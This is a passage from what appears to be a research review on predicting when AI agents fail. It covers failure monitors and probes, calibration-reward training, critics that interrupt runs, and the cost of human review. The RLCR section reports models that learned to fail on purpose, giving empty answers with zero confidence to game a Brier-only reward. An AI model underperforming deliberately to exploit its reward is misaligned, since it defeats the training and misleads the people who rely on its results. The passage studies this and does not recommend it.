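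Ruan and colleagues' activation probes had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round of TextCraft, which is also a pooled figure. With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, at most 1% of the pairs used to compute it can come from the same task. They also found that monitors that read only the agent's behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round. This fits Bulut's explanation, because a count of errors or tokens contains little information about the task description. But TextCraft differs from the coding tasks, and the models were small, so run-level information may also have contributed to the probes' AUROC. Comparing the eight runs within each task would be enough to check this.

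Silva and colleagues' own probes had AUROCs of up to 0.83, which is compatible with the weak results that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got on the same data. The probes predict whether the current code passes the tests, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried to predict the final outcome. Before the agent's first edit, the current code nearly always fails, whatever happens later, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has made its fix yet.

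Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for useful monitoring in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They trained a small monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages. The monitor raised no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved 20.4% of the tokens that Qwen3.6-27B used on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. Pairing the runs and delaying alarms both fit the finding that run-level evidence appears late, but a monitor can also save tokens by stopping work on hard tasks.

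Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better. The alarm threshold was meant to stop 25% of successful runs, and the agent restarted each stopped task from scratch. If the alarms picked out attempts that were going worse than usual for that task, restarting would raise the overall success rate. If they reflected only how hard the task was, a fresh attempt would have the same chance of success as the stopped run, and the rate wouldn't change. The rate went from 66.6% to 66.8%, so at that threshold the alarms seem to have contained little information about the individual run, though an experiment of this size could miss a gain of a point or two.

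A pooled AUROC is still useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, knowing which tasks are hard helped more than stopping runs early. But someone who wants to interrupt failing runs needs the within-task AUROC at a fixed number of turns.

### Limits of same-task comparisons

A within-task AUROC leaves out every task on which all the attempts had the same outcome. Which tasks those are depends partly on the number of attempts. A task with success rate q shows mixed outcomes in r attempts with probability

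1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, three attempts will include both a success and a failure only 27% of the time. Datasets with few attempts per task therefore miss many of the tasks that an agent usually solves but occasionally fails, and an owner is most likely to leave those tasks unchecked.

Tasks that the agent rarely fails also count for less when they are included, because the average weights each task by its number of success-failure pairs. A task solved in five of ten attempts supplies 25 pairs, while one solved in nine of ten supplies nine. Bulut's three problems suggest that rare failures may sometimes be the easiest to recognize, and an average dominated by tasks the agent solves about half the time could hide that. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with every task weighted equally, the early results hardly changed.

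The researchers could also have missed small effects. Their test of Laguna's activations had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, so they could easily have missed an AUROC of 0.53. Wrong labels would also push the results towards 0.5, although the researchers estimate that their data contains too few of them to hide an AUROC of 0.6.

Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks. The τ²-bench check showed that task difficulty can produce high pooled scores in customer service too, but it didn't test whether monitors can recognize failing runs there. A customer's replies might reveal a mistake earlier than a code repository does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also didn't test the agent's stated confidence, which had a pooled AUROC of about 0.85 at the end of web research runs in *Last Step Matters*. That study ran every question eight times, so its data could show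 how much of the 0.85 remains when comparing attempts at the same question.

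## Training agents to state better probabilities

Platt scaling corrects an agent's probabilities after the agent has stated them, and it can't improve their ranking. Training might improve it, because training changes the probabilities the agent states. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded output more likely.

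Training for reasoning normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound solution, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing, and they add a scoring rule to the reward.

### From scoring rule to reward

The Brier score becomes a reward if we subtract it from one. An agent that states probability c earns 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, an agent whose true chance of success is p earns most on average by stating c = p:

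expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Nobody needs to know p, because outcomes alone push the agent towards it over many attempts.

The agent can also change p, its probability of success. If it fails on purpose and states 0%, it earns the full reward every time. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier reward alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

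RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) rewards success as well as calibration. The reward is Y − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is the agent's stated probability of success. An agent that states its true chance of success, p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so trying the task and stating the true chance earns a higher average reward than giving up.

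If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the agent does better by failing its harder questions on purpose. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in a small model that answered questions from supplied paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training for correctness alone, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. When the penalty counted only once, accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary training on all the datasets.

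Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On questions like those used in training, the model's accuracy was 62.1% after RLCR and 63.0% after ordinary training. Its ECE was 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR again gave a higher AUROC, 0.68 compared with 0.50, but ECE was still 0.21.

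An alternative to RLCR is to train a second model to judge the first one's answers, which takes more compute. The second model ranked answers better than RLCR on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions.

### Agents that search for answers

Giving an agent a search tool can make it overconfident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that training a 3-billion-parameter model to search raised its accuracy on factual questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, but also raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 88% to 95%. They suggest this happens because a search nearly always returns something, and the agent mistakes the results for evidence that its answer is right.

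Adding the RLCR reward raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.94, but accuracy fell to 22.3%. The published scores match those of an agent that states only 0% or 100%. Such an agent would state 100% for every question it gets right and for another 9.1% of questions that it gets wrong, and 0% for the rest, which gives the reported ECE of 0.091 and AUROC of 0.941. An owner who accepted only the 100% answers would find 71% of them right, but would have about half as many right answers as before.

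In theory, RLCR gives an agent no reason to fail on purpose. But an attempt with a 20% chance of success gets an average reward of only 0.04, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training, so an agent that is still weak gains little by trying. This probably explains much of the damage.

Xuan and colleagues solved the problem by giving every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer a reward of at most 0. Accuracy was 45.5%, AUROC was 0.70, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. If the confidence terms for right and wrong answers have equal weight, this method is the same as RLCR with a larger reward for being right. Cutting the Brier penalty to a third of its size worked nearly as well, with 44.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.68.

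### Scoring every step against the final outcome

These rewards concern an answer the agent has just given. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trains an agent to forecast at every step whether the whole run will succeed.

In the live version, the agent makes six attempts at each task. At each step it writes an action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt will succeed. When an attempt ends, the program labels all its steps with the outcome and scores each step's confidence with the Brier reward. Training then favours steps whose attempt succeeded and whose confidence scored better than the average for the six. Apart from some small extra terms, this is RLCR applied to each step.

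Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. At the first step the agent has seen the same thing in all six, so its best estimate is normally about 33%. Later, a confidence of 80% scores 0.96 in an attempt that succeeds and 0.36 in one that fails, so the agent can score higher if it can tell how an attempt is going.

One of the extra terms is a bonus that is highest when the agent states 50%. It discourages the agent from always stating 0% or 100%, but it also distorts the forecast. At the weight Hathidara used, an agent with probability p of success maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2) ÷ 1.4 instead of p, so an agent that is certain to fail should state 14%.

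### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recordings of its own untrained runs, with one run per game. The model read the start of each recording and earned rewards for copying the recorded action, stating a confidence in the right format and matching the recorded outcome. The recordings came from WebShop, the simulated shop, and two text-based environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and TextWorld, which has adventure games. The table shows AUROCs on recordings left out of training:

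| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the environments, step number and output length predicted the outcome better than the trained agent's confidence did. The last column shows the AUROCs after Hathidara used a regression to remove the part of the confidence that those two measurements explained. The trained agent's AUROCs stayed well above 0.5, while the untrained agent's were between 0.48 and 0.53 after the same adjustment, so training added information. But each game was run only once, so that information could all be about how hard the game is.

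The improvement also looks larger than it is because the untrained agent often left out its confidence, and Hathidara counted each omission as 50%. On steps where the untrained agent did state a confidence, its AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld. The WebShop results are based on only about 20 successes.

An owner who can see an agent's token probabilities may not need this training. The untrained model's token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on ALFWorld, above that of the trained model's stated confidence, and 0.81 on WebShop, slightly below it. On TextWorld, entropy was the weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.67.

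The choice of scoring rule hardly affected AUROC. On WebShop, training with each of six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without any reward for confidence. One of the six used the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration but can still produce a good ranking.

### Results with a live agent

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks:

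| Measure | Untrained | Trained (four variants) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |

Most of the improvement in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failing runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belong to successful runs. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. The Brier scores over all steps, 0.044 to 0.054, are about what the agent would get by stating the base rate every time. ECE was about 0.115 for the two variants with the bonus for staying near 50% and about 0.054 for the two with a different bonus, which fits the distortion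 calculated above.

The agent also became better at ranking. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for solving tasks and using the right format showed no such gain.

Nearly all of this comes from recognizing hard tasks sooner. In a separate check, the untrained agent was set to always choose its most likely output, and it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. It could already rank tasks well after seeing the results of one or two actions. The trained agent began to do so at the first step, before any feedback. But if the trained agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, about 35% of them would succeed, no better than with the untrained agent.

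The within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, didn't change significantly for any variant, although only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had mixed outcomes. The training method may be partly responsible. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the confidence at every step towards that outcome. The agent can learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

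On TextWorld, the trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.51, about chance. That was up from 0.48, but the control agent scored 0.52. These scores make the within-task AUROC improvements Hathidara reports, 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, weaker evidence than they seem. The share of games solved rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. On live WebShop tasks, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to measure anything within tasks.

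Each live result comes from a single training run, so another run with different random choices might rank the four variants differently.

### Probabilities the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward a confidence that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, even though many of the answers were wrong. Training adjusts the model's tendency to state each value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that says 95% almost every time learns very slowly to say 30%.

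During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The finished model still ranked answers better than the original, with an average AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the original.

To fix this, they train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 90% and the wrong ones 40%. They then choose examples so that every target appears equally often. With this added step, RLCR's average AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.86 and its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09, with no loss of accuracy.

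These targets teach the model about both the question and the individual answer, and Hathidara's agent seems to need both. Nobody appears to have tried them on runs with many steps, or reported how well the resulting model separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Larger models and realistic tasks

There seems to be no published test of these rewards on a leading commercial model, or on long professional work such as repairing software. Most of the models tested have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Hathidara trained a 14-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

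Xuan and colleagues ran what is probably the most realistic test so far, letting their trained agents search the live web. These agents were better calibrated than agents given ordinary training, and their accuracy was within a point, but the questions were short and factual. When they trained an agent to solve competition mathematics by running code, its ECE on the 2024 problems fell only from 0.69 to 0.57.

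Nobody has published a test of this training on software tasks, and access is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the runs. Outsiders can't usually train the leading models this way. Hathidara's live training took 2,880 runs, which would cost only $2,000 to $3,000 at the prices Ge and colleagues give for SWE-bench Verified, although training a large model on them would cost more.

Developers can also try to improve an agent's stated probabilities by changing its prompts instead of training it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tested this on models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agent recorded its confidence and its doubts at each step to read later. On ALFWorld, this alone reduced the ECE of the last stated confidence from 0.31 to 0.11. When the agent also had to reconsider any action it had low confidence in, the ECE was 0.17. Hathidara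 measured ECE over steps instead of whole runs and used a much smaller model, so we can't tell from these two studies whether training works better than prompting.

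## What weak prediction costs in deployment

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 100 of them, and its owner has time to review 200. She reviews the 200 tasks with the lowest confidence and accepts the rest. How many failures get past her depends on how well the confidence ranks the tasks:

| AUROC | Failures caught in 200 reviews | Failure rate among the 800 unreviewed tasks | Reviews needed to catch 90 failures |
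|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 10.0% | 900 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 8.8% | 830 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 7.2% | 725 |
| 0.85 | 66 | 4.2% | 474 |
| 0.95 | 88 | 1.5% | 223 |

Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.60 for stated confidence on SWE-bench Pro. At that level, the owner catches only ten more failures than she would by choosing 200 tasks at random.

The table assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal spread, with the successes' curve d standard deviations higher. The gap between a random success's score and a random failure's is then also normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

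AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.85 gives a d of 1.47. If the failures' curve has its centre at zero, the review threshold t must satisfy

100 × Φ(t) + 900 × Φ(t − d) = 200

The solution is t = 0.42. About 66% of failures score below that, so the owner catches 66 failures and also reviews 134 successes. The other 34 failures are among the 800 tasks she accepts, a failure rate of 4.2%.

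Real scores may not follow normal curves, and predictors with the same AUROC can then catch very different numbers of failures. With normal curves, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches 50 failures in 200 reviews. Of the two earlier examples with the same AUROC, the predictor that could pick out only half the successes catches 36, and the one that could pick out only half the failures catches 58. An owner with a few hundred graded runs is therefore better off counting the failures among her lowest scores than relying on the formula.

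### When a review is worth its cost

If the owner can pay for more reviews, she has to decide how many are worth buying. Reviewing a task saves money on average if

q × h × L > c

where q is the task's chance of failure, h is the share of failures that the reviewer finds and fixes, L is the cost of a failure that gets through, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $10, a failure costs $200 and the reviewer catches 80% of failures. The owner should then review every task with more than a 6.25% chance of failure.

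If she can't tell the tasks apart, each has a 10% chance of failure and she should review all of them. That costs $10,000 for the reviews and $4,000 for the 20 failures that the reviewer misses. Reviewing nothing would cost $20,000. Better prediction lets her skip the safest tasks:

| AUROC | Tasks worth reviewing | Total cost of reviews and missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | $14,000 |
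| 0.60 | 899 | $13,850 |
| 0.85 | 401 | $10,250 |
| 0.95 | 247 | $7,800 |
| 1.00 | 100 | $5,000 |

With an AUROC of 0.60, prediction saves about 1% compared with reviewing everything. Raising it to 0.85 saves another $3,600.

These savings also depend on calibration, because the rule compares a probability with a fixed cut-off. If the agent were overconfident and its predicted chance of failure never exceeded 5%, the owner would review nothing and lose $20,000, even if the agent's AUROC were 0.95. She could avoid this by correcting the probabilities with Platt scaling.

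Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a fuller version of the rule that counts the losses remaining after review, including those from reviewer error, and caps the share of documents that people can check. Reviewers can do net harm by changing correct answers. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental classifier was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Passing its doubtful cases to reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. In the same study, review cost slightly more than full automation when missed cases had a low cost, but 78% less when a missed case cost 20 times as much.

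The simple rule treats each task separately, but an agent's mistake can spoil later work that depends on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the calculation. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one such action and β the strength of the knock-on effect, the average cost per action is

(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

Without knock-on effects, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h is larger than c and nothing if h is smaller. With them, reviewing some of the actions can be cheapest even when h is smaller than c. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then (c − h) ÷ (2βh), provided this is below 1. If a review costs $1, an unreviewed action does 30 cents of harm on average and β is 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The owner still needs some ability to predict failures to choose the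 other 22% well.

Evidence from real agents also suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review they need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 750 clinical audits, such as checking a patient's record for kidney injury in the 48 hours after a CT scan. Each agent returned a verdict and a stated confidence, and the researchers used a policy to select which verdicts should go to a clinician. They chose the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then tested it on held-out cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but reaching a 76% target required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

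That is a lot of review for a gain of about three points. A clinician who made no mistakes could raise GPT-5.4 to 76% by checking a random 12% of its cases. The published shares presumably allow for fallible reviewers, a safety margin in the statistical test, or both, so the difference between the two agents is more informative than either share alone.

### Letting models choose their own contracts

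An agent can also use its own predictions to turn down work it expects to fail. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one Python problem. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next. The researchers chose problems so that each model could solve about half of them, and ran 512 series. On average, a model would earn nothing if it accepted every contract or declined them all, and 50 cents per offer if it had perfect foresight.

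Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half. This raised its profits, although its AUROC did not improve and its stated chance of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 had similar experiences but remained as confident as before and earned roughly nothing. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money by the ninth contract, again mainly by accepting fewer. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

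A model that accepts every contract makes no use of its ability to rank them, so it can earn more by being choosier even if its ranking doesn't improve. If its confidence scores for successes and failures follow normal curves and its AUROC is 0.65, accepting the half of the contracts it is most confident about gives it a 61% success rate and earns it 11 cents per offer. That is the most it can earn at any threshold. To earn 27 cents per offer, it would need an AUROC of 0.85.

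Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. The bad decisions came from estimates that were too high, so an owner could probably improve the decisions by correcting the estimates before the model decides. The team's companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, reports a similar result for a simulated agent that gathers resources, where the models beat chance only after recalibration and only in a narrow range of conditions. These results all come from short problems, again with reasoning switched off. Agents that can look into a task before committing to it might choose better.

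### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

An owner may want to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed budget of computation, rather than pay for reviews. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picked a task, and the simulation drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, subtracted the tokens it used from the budget and returned its result. Solved tasks left the pool.

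The simplest policy, round-robin, tries each task in turn. With 2 million tokens and 500 software tasks, it solved an average of 53.0 tasks using runs from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another policy ranked each task by a different model's success rate on it (Laguna-XS.2), divided by the average number of tokens Qwen used on it. This policy solved 166.6 tasks, close to the 172.9 solved by an oracle given Qwen's true success rates. In the most favourable setting, ranking solved 3.5 times as many tasks as round-robin.

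This is a large gain, but not all of it comes from predicting failure. Ranking by cost as well as difficulty favours cheap tasks, which round-robin doesn't do. A real owner also wouldn't know the average costs in advance. Another model's results aren't always a good guide to difficulty. On a different collection, with a different pair of models, an adaptive policy that started with no information about difficulty solved 52.5 tasks, while one that started from the other model's results solved 46.1. Counting solved tasks suits a company that has a long list of optional improvements and can leave the hard ones for later, but not one that must fix every fault on its list.

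Stopping runs early helped much less than choosing tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a monitor that judged each run after five turns, tuned its threshold on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The monitor alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing policy alone, and no more than round-robin. These results came from a simulation that favoured stopping, because it counted nothing against the budget after the monitor had stopped a run.

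The researchers then simulated monitors of known skill to find how accurate one must be for stopping runs to help. For the runs of Laguna-XS.2, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 that early in a run. The required AUROC is probably higher for small budgets because the policy then chooses tasks that the agent nearly always solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop. For the runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

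These thresholds apply to decisions made after five turns. A monitor that waits longer has better evidence but saves less by stopping the run, and the replay didn't test that trade-off. The figures also leave out other benefits of stopping a run, such as preventing an agent from damaging a live system.

### When acting on a warning makes things worse

A monitor can also interrupt a run and try to correct it. This can do more damage than stopping the run, though it seems safer. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure at each step of a run. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks left out of training. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and made it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

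The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and its best result from four versions with the critic. Each version paired one of the two kinds of intervention with either corrected or uncorrected probabilities. HotPotQA has factual questions that require combining information from several documents.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without critic | Best version with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
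| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic never raised the success rate on the first two benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's by between 25 and 30 points. The GAIA figures come from only 30 tasks, but a 30-point loss is too large to be due to chance. On ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agents usually failed anyway, only Qwen's gain was statistically significant.

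On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. Undoing a correct answer often led the agent to drop it and start an unnecessary search, which set off further interventions until the critic had used all three of its interventions. The agent then often failed to recover, even with plenty of steps left. The critic's timing was hardly better than chance. With Qwen, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the critic, 49% when interrupted at random just as often, and 57% when left alone.

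This may be partly because the AUROC of 0.94 was calculated by pooling runs from just 21 held-out tasks, so it may mostly reflect how hard each task is.

Vasudev and colleagues give a simple condition for when interventions help. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without them, r the share of those that the interventions rescue, and d the share of would-be successes that they ruin. The success rate then changes by

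p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d ÷ (r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of Qwen's failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. They would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time.

The condition is much harder to meet for an agent that succeeds nine times in ten. Interventions would have to rescue failing runs at more than nine times the rate at which they ruin good ones. If they rescued half the failures, they could ruin at most 5.6% of the successes. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. For such an agent, 50 tasks would include only about five failures, so a trial of that size might reveal serious harm but couldn't measure the rescue rate precisely.

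Better prediction alone wouldn't help much with these interventions. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the success rate on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points, although that takes roughly twice the compute and assumes perfect judgment. This fits the finding in *Last Step Matters* that restarting after low final confidence worked better than interrupting.

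### How good an agent must be to work without review

In all these examples, an owner can limit the damage from weak prediction by reviewing more of the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should therefore rise with an agent's autonomy. A coding assistant's bad suggestion is a nuisance to a programmer who reads it before using it, but the mistakes of an agent that answers customers or manages a database unattended take effect immediately. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification before entering service.

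In March 2026, the Princeton team made similar proposals to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The team asked NIST to standardize tests that repeat each task, vary the wording and compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. It also recommended that companies retest agents regularly, because a model update can make an agent more accurate but less reliable, and that unattended agents have a way to undo their actions. It is unclear whether any regulator requires such measures or any leading AI company routinely publishes them for its agents.

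One objection is that nobody will need to predict failures once agents are capable enough never to fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people will keep moving on to harder tasks as agents improve. In their blog post, they concede that they could be wrong about how fast reliability will improve. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt that progress will follow it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

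The rule for when review pays suggests that the objection is right for only some work. Suppose an agent's failures are unpredictable, a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches 80% of failures. If a failure costs $200, review stops being worthwhile once the agent succeeds more than 93.75% of the time, which agents already do on some routine work. That threshold rises to 99.9% if a failure costs $12,500, and to 99.999% if it costs $1.25 million. The range of 99.9% to 99.999% that the Princeton paper gives for high-stakes work is therefore reasonable when failures cost roughly that much, but far too strict for a misfiled document.

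Reviews also find fewer failures when the agent fails less often. With normal curves and an AUROC of 0.85, reviewing 200 of 1,000 tasks catches 66 failures if 10% of the tasks fail, or one for every three reviews. If only 1% fail, 200 reviews catch about seven of the ten failures, or one for every 27 reviews. A reviewer who finds failures this rarely may stop looking carefully.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. An agent that helps with brainstorming shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, so a low consistency score can be good. They reply that users can ignore the measures that don't suit their purpose. The objection is weaker for prediction, since it is hard to think of a use where an owner would prefer not to know which results are bad.

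The paper doesn't address a more serious challenge, which is that cheap checking could replace prediction. If the owner in the earlier example had an automatic check that cost $1 a task and caught 80% of failures, she could run it on all 1,000 tasks. Her total cost would be $5,000, the same as with $10 reviews and perfect prediction. Where such a check exists, improving it is probably a better investment than improving the agent's confidence estimates.

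But many kinds of work have no easy check that covers what the owner cares about. Even in software, which has automatic tests, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed them. A check also comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. People have to review whatever the check leaves undecided, and their time is limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity for review doesn't grow just because its agents can write more code. It cites evidence that people engage more with checking when it takes less effort, so it recommends presenting work so that errors are easy to find.

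*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that agents do the routine checking and condense long logs into evidence that people can read. People would then review only cases that are disputed, need someone's authority or could have serious consequences. Each review would take less effort, but someone or something would still have to predict which cases need it. The paper also warns that people who see only rare, difficult cases may lose the practice they need to handle them.

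### Failures that differ in cost

AUROC gives every failure the same weight. Suppose 95 of the agent's 100 failures cost $10 each and the other five cost $10,000 each. The owner again reviews the 200 tasks with the lowest confidence, and this time she fixes every failure she sees:

| What the predictor can do | AUROC | Cost of the failures she misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the $10 failures below everything else and the $10,000 ones at random | 0.975 | $44,200 |
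| Ranks the $10,000 failures below everything else and the $10 ones at random | 0.525 | $760 |

The predictor in the second row is nearly worthless by AUROC, but it saves her more than $43,000 compared with the other. The example is extreme, but agents' failures do vary this much in cost. In customer service, a clumsy reply and an unauthorized refund both count as one failed task.

The owner can rank tasks by expected loss, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the harm it would do, instead of by the chance alone. She often knows something about the potential harm beforehand, since a task that can move money or delete data can do more damage than one that only reads files. Chatrath and colleagues' framework also lets an owner limit the average loss in the worst cases, so a policy that rarely fails still doesn't qualify if its failures are disastrous.

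Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add that some errors are easier to fix than others. They rank each answer by

review value = chance of error × ease of repair × severity ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors, and there was capacity to review 144 of them. Ranking answers by the chance of error alone and ranking them by review value scored almost equally well on the usual measures of prediction, and both filled nearly the whole review queue with wrong answers. But only about 43 of the errors in the queue ranked by chance of error could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by review value.

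Despite the gain, ranking by review value left more of the most severe errors unreviewed, because some of them were also the hardest to repair. The test gave no credit for catching an error without repairing it, although an owner can often just reject a bad answer. Park and colleagues assigned ease of repair by type of error and didn't measure how people handled the answers. Their test therefore shows that the order of review can matter a great deal, but not how much a real team would gain.

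### Thresholds on new work

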